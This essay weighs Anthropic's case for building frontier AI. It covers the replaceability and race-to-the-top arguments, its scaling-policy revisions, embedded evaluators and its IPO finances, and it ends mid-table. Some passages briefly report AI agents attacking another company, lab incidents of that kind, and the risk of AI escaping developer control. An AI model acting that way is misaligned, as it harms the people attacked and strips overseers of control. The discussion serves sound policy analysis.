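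The case for joining a lab also depends on the person's role. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a large funder of AI safety research to help design Claude's character and constitution. If he writes a better constitution than the next candidate would have, he may reduce risk without making the model much more capable. This argument does not apply to an engineer who makes training more efficient.

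The replaceability argument is also weaker when many people rely on it at once. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. Likewise, several labs could each be replaceable and still be jointly responsible for a race that none of them could have started on its own.

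### Would others build it anyway?

Over short periods, the answer is probably yes. By Amodei's account, American labs usually trail one another by no more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. He was explaining why Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks was a substantial concession.

The gaps may also matter more than they used to. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week lead represents about as much progress as a 12-week lead did in 2025.

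Claude Mythos illustrates how long a lead lasts. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

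About eight months passed between Anthropic's first such model and a nearly equal one that nobody can withdraw. However, the comparison covers only one skill and comes from Anthropic, which benefits when people believe its rivals are close. The comparison is consistent with Amodei's estimate of how far China lags, but his estimate isn't independent support because he runs Anthropic.

Labs that are only slightly behind the leader might still progress much more slowly without one, just as a cyclist riding in someone else's slipstream may finish a second behind but be much slower alone. Followers know which abilities are possible, can study published methods and can point to the leader when they ask investors for money. If the leaders stopped, the followers might soon catch up and then find further progress harder.

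Amodei's case that powerful AI is inevitable rests on its simplicity and profitability as well as its closeness. In January 2026 he called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple", little more than the right combination of data and computation. He thought its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor, or arguably once it had learned to control fire. He also pointed to the trillions of dollars a year companies could earn from AI, and called the resulting reluctance to restrain it a trap.

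Even a simple formula can be expensive to follow, though. In the same essay, Amodei proposed slowing authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. That can work only if developers who know the formula still depend on hardware that governments can withhold. He also wrote in January that even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted to slow it and hoped to gain an extra year or two. If governments and companies can postpone AI by two years, it is less inevitable than fire.

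Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation changes what makes money. He blames the present race on a handful of companies that compete for customers and investors with few restraints. Anthropic is one of them, and he thought it was winning. When he wrote in September, the company was preparing to go public, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and nearing two consecutive profitable quarters. Its initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record.

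Karpf and Amodei agree more than they seem to, since both think money drives the race and want governments to change the incentives. Karpf's point is a reason to doubt that frontier AI is inevitable in the long run, because laws could make it less profitable or slower to build. But until such laws exist, investors who have put in tens of billions are unlikely to give up because one competitor withdraws. The premise that others will build is stronger when one company withdraws alone than when several governments act together.

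### The argument from authoritarian rivals

Amodei worries most that authoritarian states would keep building AI if every company in the democratic world stopped, whether by agreement or by law. He argues that AI is too valuable to these states economically and militarily for them to give it up, and that nobody could enforce a deal.

Amodei also thinks the result would be terrible. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". Dictators today need many people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that limit. An army of automated drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would resist, and surveillance systems could work out the most private details of every citizen's life.

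Even if he is right about all of this, the argument supports keeping democratic countries ahead much more than it supports any one company. If the United States leads China by six to 12 months and the second American lab is three months behind the first, the first lab's withdrawal would still leave an American lead of three to nine months. Losing those three months would matter, and a three-month lead would be uncomfortably thin. But the withdrawal would not automatically put China first, and the US government could recover some of the lead through tighter export controls.

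Some critics doubt that an authoritarian government is a threat to other countries. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* includes the objection that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people, and that Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of Chinese AI repression. In his commentary on "The Adolescence of Technology", Mowshowitz adds that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

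A regime's type does not determine its intentions abroad, but this objection doesn't address all of Amodei's concern. He also warned that a country with a large lead in AI could use that lead to gain power over other countries. Even if a government has no such plans today, other countries might not want to depend on its restraint. Repression of more than a billion people would also be a catastrophe even if it stayed within one country.

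Loss of control is harder to fit into the argument. If an AI system escapes its developers' control, it matters little which government they lived under. Amodei admits that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He proposes that democracies use the time that export controls buy to build more carefully. But in January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected such measures. Without that extra time, fear of China becomes a reason for American labs to hurry, which raises the risk of losing control.

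Amodei no longer treats cooperation with the Chinese government as impossible. His September plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments where compliance can be checked, and in November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is much less than an agreement to limit training, but it is more than he expected in January.

### How each new lab helps to make the prediction true

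A lab that builds frontier AI because others will build it anyway becomes another developer for the next group of founders to worry about. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI. Both groups could point to an existing developer they trusted less than themselves.

In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which pushes its rivals to race as well. He thinks the company could encourage good practice from second place. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field, and writes that a careful lab can still influence its competitors when it isn't leading, though less powerfully.

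Anthropic's founders also contributed to the race before the company existed. Their work on the scaling laws helped justify the effort they led at OpenAI to train GPT-3, which Anthropic in 2023 called arguably the first modern large language model. GPT-3 then helped convince other companies that scaling worked. Somebody else might have trained a similar model soon afterwards, especially if the formula is as simple as Amodei says, but the founders would not have been easy to replace.

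Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its part in the commercial race. It held back the first version of Claude in 2022, and OpenAI started the race with ChatGPT that November. Google and OpenAI would have competed with each other even without Anthropic.

How much the objection matters depends on what the labs want. If each lab would most like everyone to hold back, and would build only to avoid being left behind, then the belief that others will build is self-fulfilling, and a credible agreement could end the race. If each lab would rather build while its rivals hold back, the agreement would also need inspections and penalties. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But they gave up nothing by doing so, and the sums investors are offering give each lab a strong incentive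 to keep building if the others stop.

Founding a lab and continuing to run one are also separate decisions. Anthropic may have helped create a race that it could no longer stop by leaving. In that case, founding the company in 2021 made the world more dangerous, but closing it in 2026 might still do more harm than good.

### Amodei's reply about "cosmic dice"

In his November essay, Amodei gives his most direct answer to people who ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. He thinks the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so it is fundamentally wrong to picture building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as he says these people often do.

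For example, he says that whether criminals can use a model to attack computers or build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends, in his view, on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company is willing or legally obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He accepts that the risk will never be zero, but believes the right choices can make it very small.

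The reply matters because, if every frontier model carried the same fixed danger, a careful lab could only add risk by building another. Amodei is surely right that developers differ. The Mythos delay gave a small group of cyber-defence partners four months with the model before its general release, and about eight months before GLM-5.3 came close to matching its capability. Somebody was going to have that capability eventually, and it probably helped that defenders had it first. Mowshowitz also grants that developers can make the risks much worse through mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

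But a careful lab can still raise the total risk. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that three labs each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a fourth lab is 20 times safer, at 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Three labs at 2 percent each | 5.88 percent |
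| The careful lab joins and nothing else changes | 5.97 percent |
| The careful lab joins and its rivals fall to 1.9 percent each | 5.69 percent |
| The careful lab takes the place of one rival | 4.06 percent |

If the careful lab joins and nothing else changes, it adds about 0.09 percentage points of risk, three times the increase that would cancel a one-month gain in the earlier example. Its rivals could offset this by lowering their own risk only slightly, from 2 percent to about 1.97 percent. But if competition from the lab made them hurry and raised their risk to about 2.03 percent, the total increase would be twice as large.

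In practice, failures at different labs would be correlated. Amodei has warned that AI companies share many of their training and safety techniques, which could therefore fail in similar ways. An extra lab with the same flaw as its rivals adds less new risk than the formula suggests. But if a safety method doesn't work on more capable models, rivals won't make anyone safer by copying it.

The dice picture would also be more accurate if the problem were unsolvable. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such a world might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. Careful training would then make today's models behave better without making their successors safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that care can make the risk very small. The examples in the essay support the weaker claim that care reduces risk, but they don't show how much risk would remain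 in systems far more capable than any built so far.

### Evidence that a lab reduces risk

Amodei says that the risk depends on who builds AI, so Anthropic has to show that its own involvement reduces that risk. Good intentions are not enough, and neither are large benefits, since the example above suggests that a tiny increase in risk can cancel them.

Anthropic accepted a similar burden in 2023, when it resolved not to rule out the pessimistic scenario without sufficient evidence. Harlan Stewart, quoted by Mowshowitz, contrasts this with Amodei's statement in January 2026 that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The comparison is a little unfair, because Amodei was discussing when governments should impose rules, while the 2023 statement was about how Anthropic itself should behave. But a company deciding whether to train its next model is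 deciding how it should behave, so the stricter 2023 standard should apply.

Amodei has offered some evidence. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic over its response to a backlash against a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. According to Constantin, the list included the Mythos delay and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. Amodei also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

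These decisions show that Anthropic is sometimes willing to make sacrifices for safety. They don't show its net effect, because a company that lists its good decisions leaves out the ones that went against safety. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires sacrifice, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and that sometimes outside pressure leaves it no choice. Blocking a would-be bioweapon maker also does less good if he can get help from another model.

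Other evidence points the opposite way. In September, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had milder incidents similar to the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR also found that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it was a year ago, which suggests that the lab may be adding to the acceleration it fears, unless rivals would have moved just as quickly without it.

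METR's review is still encouraging in one respect, because Anthropic let outsiders look at internal data and they published a conclusion the company might not have liked. More reviews like this could show whether Anthropic's safeguards work and how often its models misbehave. But inspecting Anthropic alone could not establish that the company lowers the total risk. That would require finding out what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs do differently because Anthropic exists.

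## The claim that a careful lab makes its rivals safer

Amodei believes rivals behave differently because Anthropic exists, and he calls this process a race to the top. Competition usually tempts companies to cut corners, but he thinks a careful lab can use the same pressure to spread better habits. He doesn't use the phrase to mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

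### The four steps

Amodei and his colleagues have described the mechanism in several places. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A lab adopts a responsible practice and shows that a successful company can afford it.
2. Recruits reward the lab for it, and sometimes customers and the press do too.
3. Rivals copy the practice so that they don't lose out.
4. Regulators can then require it of everyone.

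Amodei's main evidence for the middle steps comes from recruiting. He asks recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

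This is plausible, because few people can train frontier models and the labs compete hard for them. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it helps with hiring. Even when candidates are sincere, the incentive has limits. A rival gains no hiring advantage from copying a practice that recruits never hear about, and it will hesitate to adopt one whose drawbacks outweigh the value of the recruits.

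Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, gives the clearest argument for the last step. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that in the present political climate, regulators will find it much easier to require measures developers already take than ones nobody takes. In his experience, officials care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down.

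Leading the field makes the race to the top work better but, as Amodei admits, it also speeds up AI development. It therefore matters how much Anthropic needs to lead, and its statements on this have varied. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which includes Anthropic's comment after a White House agreement on AI that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded in October that the company could have handled this better, but wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. A month later he added in a footnote that it still works from behind, though less powerfully. If it works nearly as well from second place, Anthropic could get most of the benefit while speeding up AI development less.

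### Safety frameworks

Anthropic's favourite example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that no company had published such a policy before. The policy made if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards before going further if a model became capable of something dangerous. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest expertise to make biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

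OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies copied the basic structure of Anthropic's policy, which is to test for dangerous capabilities and link each capability threshold to safeguards. In its review of that policy, Anthropic (2026) claims that both companies followed "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight. Anthropic adds that some companies also adopted classifiers like its own, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with biological weapons.

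Rivals might well have adopted safety frameworks anyway. Karnofsky recalls that in 2023 he worked with METR, the non-profit evaluator, to develop and pitch the idea of scaling policies. He did not yet work at Anthropic, although he is married to its president. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised safety frameworks at a second summit in Seoul, a few days after Google DeepMind released its own. Anthropic probably made the frameworks arrive sooner and gave the others a working example, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind would likely have had something similar by 2025 without it.

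The policies then influenced the law, much as predicted in the fourth step. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky counts this as a success, but he doesn't think any legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

That duty is worth something if a written policy changes what a company does, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's did. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and he believes that without the policy it would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that jailbreak resistance deserved so much of the company's effort. He also worries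 that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and neglect more ordinary security.

### Interpretability research

Anthropic has also influenced its rivals by publishing its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in 2025, Amodei said the company had funded this work from the beginning, although it had no commercial value for about four years. He said Anthropic published all of it so that others could benefit.

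Other labs used the same methods as Anthropic. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity inside a small language model into thousands of features that people can recognise, such as DNA sequences or legal language. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had published a similar analysis of GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its own open models.

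However, an independent group had published the same approach a few weeks before Anthropic did. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whom Amodei credits with founding the field, had also worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI. The research would have happened without Anthropic, though probably with less money and fewer people.

This case also gives Anthropic little reason to lead the market. Other researchers can use a good method even if its inventors don't have the best-selling model. The inventors may need access to a large model to develop the method, as Anthropic argued in 2023, but they don't need to be ahead of everyone else.

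### Embedded evaluators

The fastest case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Infobae wrote that no other lab had such an arrangement.

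Altman replied within hours. He called the commitment a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also endorsed the essay within two days. But Musk's reply was three words long and outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

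This is better evidence of influence than the scaling policies, because Altman was openly answering Amodei. But he also had reasons of his own. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR had published an investigation of their behaviour on 26 August, so OpenAI might have invited outsiders in even without Anthropic's example. His promise was also easy to make, and its value depends on how OpenAI reacts when an evaluator wants to publish something damaging.

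Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Before the end of September, less than three weeks after the company's promise, the White House recommended similar steps to the whole industry in its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic's Amodei said in 2025 that other companies sometimes do something great "and we follow them". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time. OpenAI asked other labs to publish the same figures and suggested using them to help control the pace of AI development. If Anthropic publishes its own, OpenAI will have started a race to the top that made the industry a little more transparent.

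### The pledge to pause

All these practices let a company keep building at close to full speed. But in its original scaling policy, Anthropic also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which meant it would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready.

Some supporters expected a lot from scaling policies. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right* defended them as a realistic route to a pause, with labs adopting them first and governments later. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if a company couldn't develop safeguards quickly enough, though its author did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. In 2025, Amodei was proud of Anthropic's record. He contrasted the company with others and said its commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well.

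Anthropic had already loosened some of them by then, and it soon loosened more. In October 2024 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it reached the previous one, but it did not acknowledge the change until March 2025. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one did not significantly change that danger.

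The pledge to pause disappeared in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to act in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
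|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

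The table has no row for rivals that are close behind and careless, even though Anthropic says it has to build in that situation. The third row applies the race to the top to Anthropic itself, but even there the company promises only to try to copy affordable safety measures.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping it

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

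The company also found its thresholds harder to use than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, and newer models were available before longer studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't be sure whether a model had crossed one.

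The safeguards for more powerful models were another problem. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would need to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to do that without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down by a comparable amount. He also felt enormous pressure to find that the models hadn't crossed a danger threshold, because employees knew that under the pledge, declaring one crossed could force Anthropic to stop. He doesn't believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

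That last argument is a good one, because a safety policy does harm if it gives a company a reason not to recognise danger. GovAI agrees that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. But the same argument works against almost any burdensome commitment, because the burden gives a company a motive to ignore danger as well as a motive to prepare for it. Another way to deal with the problem would be to have independent evaluators decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

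People still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old text was clearly worded as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust. He lists the commitments Anthropic abandoned, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

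If Anthropic's example can lead its rivals to adopt stronger safety policies, it can also lead them to adopt weaker ones. GovAI worried that other companies would use the new version of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own. But Anthropic was not the first to make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

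Version 3.0 also added practices that rivals could copy. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will publish such reports and that people will compare them. But he thinks no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy, and that some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. His view implies that the race to the top can spread tests, classifiers and reports, but not practices that would make a company fall behind its rivals.

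### The dispute over pushing the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought the company had ruled out leading the race. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, came away believing that it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from speaking with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first.

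The company's first releases fit that description. Amodei said in 2025 that the company had held back the first Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as the most capable model available. Later releases have also repeatedly advanced the frontier.

Some Anthropic employees have since described the earlier restraint as a priority at the time rather than a commitment. The evidence for a promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei made one, described a plan that later changed, or was unclear. Any of these would be a problem for investors and employees who relied on what they heard. Amodei maintains that the strategy has always been the race to the top, and says he has learned repeatedly that it works much better at the frontier.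 That may explain why the company stopped holding back.

The delay in 2022 is a small test of his theory. Anthropic gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT, but its delay didn't persuade OpenAI to wait. The test isn't entirely fair, because rivals can't copy restraint they don't know about, and few people outside Anthropic knew it had a model to release.

### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and draws its rivals into both. The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices should therefore be weighed against the evidence that they copy its products.

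That evidence is circumstantial, but it resembles the evidence for the scaling policies. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool two months later and Google did so after four months, compared with three and eight months for their safety frameworks. If rivals' quick imitation of Anthropic's scaling policy shows that Anthropic made the industry safer, their quick imitation of Claude Code suggests that it also made the industry faster. OpenAI and Google had worked on AI for programmers long before Claude Code and might have built these tools anyway, but they might also have written their safety frameworks without Anthropic's example.

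Coding tools matter more than most products because they speed up AI research. Claude writes over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Competition in coding tools is still intense. Google claims that Gemini 4 Neon, which it released in November 2026, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Rivals can also learn directly from a leading model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Amodei's September essay calls for a crackdown on distillation to protect America's lead over China, so he evidently believes that frontier products help competitors catch up. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* goes further and argues that the company's early researchers did not put safety first or set the right example.

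Some acceleration would be easier to accept if the practices Anthropic spreads were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are not, and the company's own policy partly supports him. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its internal development and test its models systematically, but says it cannot guarantee the result. Even if every rival copied that plan exactly, the industry could still fall short of what Anthropic thinks is necessary.

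Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if every competitor copied Anthropic's practice, people would have less than a quarter of the time he thinks they need to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

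## Whether revenue and programs match the promised benefits

Anthropic says it needs commercial success to stay at the frontier, and it now has a great deal of it. The company filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus covers what Anthropic earns, what it has agreed to spend and how many shares it has set aside for the public good. The prospectus and the company's announcements about its charitable programs allow a rough comparison of what Anthropic has promised with what it has done.

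Anthropic has promised these benefits to investors as well as the public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company wrote that AI could help cure major diseases like cancer, and listed this alongside coding, building financial models and automating routine tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei again spoke about his father's illness and how AI could speed up medical progress.

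Anthropic's legal purpose is much vaguer than the forecasts in "Machines of Loving Grace." Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic must also weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. It could do all this without funding any medical research, so the essay's forecasts are goals rather than obligations.

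### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* with third-quarter results from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
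| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of that is an accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflects the increase in the notes' value as the company became more valuable.

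Most customers pay by use. Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to bring in "the substantial majority" of revenue for the foreseeable future. Under this model, a million words of output earn Anthropic about the same whether the customer is studying malaria or writing advertisements. Revenue therefore measures how much work people can afford to give Claude rather than how much good that work does.

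Anthropic's most important customers are large companies. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than half of the Fortune 500, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, though none exceeded 10 percent. Anthropic says its customers use Claude for coding, research, analysis and other complex work. Customer counts don't show whether the buyers are hospitals or hedge funds, so revenue by industry would be far more useful for judging the promised benefits.

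Anthropic's description of its market suggests where it expects to make money. Mint reports that the company effectively put the opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. Medical researchers are a small minority of knowledge workers. The estimate also values work at what employers pay for it, which gives little weight to the needs of people in poor countries.

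Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That share of nine months of revenue would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI labs engaged in distillation.

Anthropic also interviewed 58 customers over two months, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, about what they get for their money, and published the results on 23 November 2026. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that customers more often valued Claude for letting them do more work or provide better service than for cutting costs. Of 100 internal programs customers had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software.

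That is some support for Amodei's forecast of economic growth, since growth means producing more. But the evidence comes from a small group of businesses that had already chosen to buy Claude, and Anthropic interviewed them itself. The effects on workers were less encouraging. Only two of the 58 companies reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten had hired more.

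### The computing bill

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, well over its revenue for the year. In the first half of 2026 it spent almost $9 billion, but that was about 55 percent of its revenue.

Anthropic has agreed to spend much more. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Other totals differ because they count different things. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with named suppliers and gets about $637 billion. Mint gives $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, and reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

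On any of these counts, Anthropic needs to keep growing. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months alone. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the IPO, so it isn't about to run out of money. But $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. A post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts.

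These contracts put pressure on Anthropic to sell its computing capacity to whoever pays most. A university that wants to run thousands of AI agents on a neglected disease has to compete for that capacity with banks and software companies. But the same computers can do biological research as easily as accounting, so Anthropic will already have the hardware to run Amodei's virtual biologist if it becomes possible.

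### What scientists do with Claude

Amodei expects some of the greatest benefits to come from science, and Anthropic has studied how scientists use its models. It classified about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by field and task, without recording the research itself. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, about 129,000 of the sessions took place in Claude's general products and 78,000 in Claude Code.

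Computer science was the largest field in the general products, with 11.9 percent of research sessions. Engineering had 8.4 percent and medicine 7.7 percent. Computer scientists were much more overrepresented in Claude Code, where they accounted for 32.7 percent of the sessions but make up only 4.3 percent of the world's researchers. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of the world's researchers and accounted for 15.2 percent of the Claude Code sessions, almost 13 times their share.

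That is unsurprising, because people who write programs for a living have the most use for a programming tool. But it means a good deal of Claude's contribution to science is a contribution to AI research. That research may eventually help biology by producing better models, but it also speeds up the development of the technology Anthropic considers dangerous.

Anthropic then compared what researchers ask Claude to do with how they spend their working time:

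| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of research sessions in Claude's general products |
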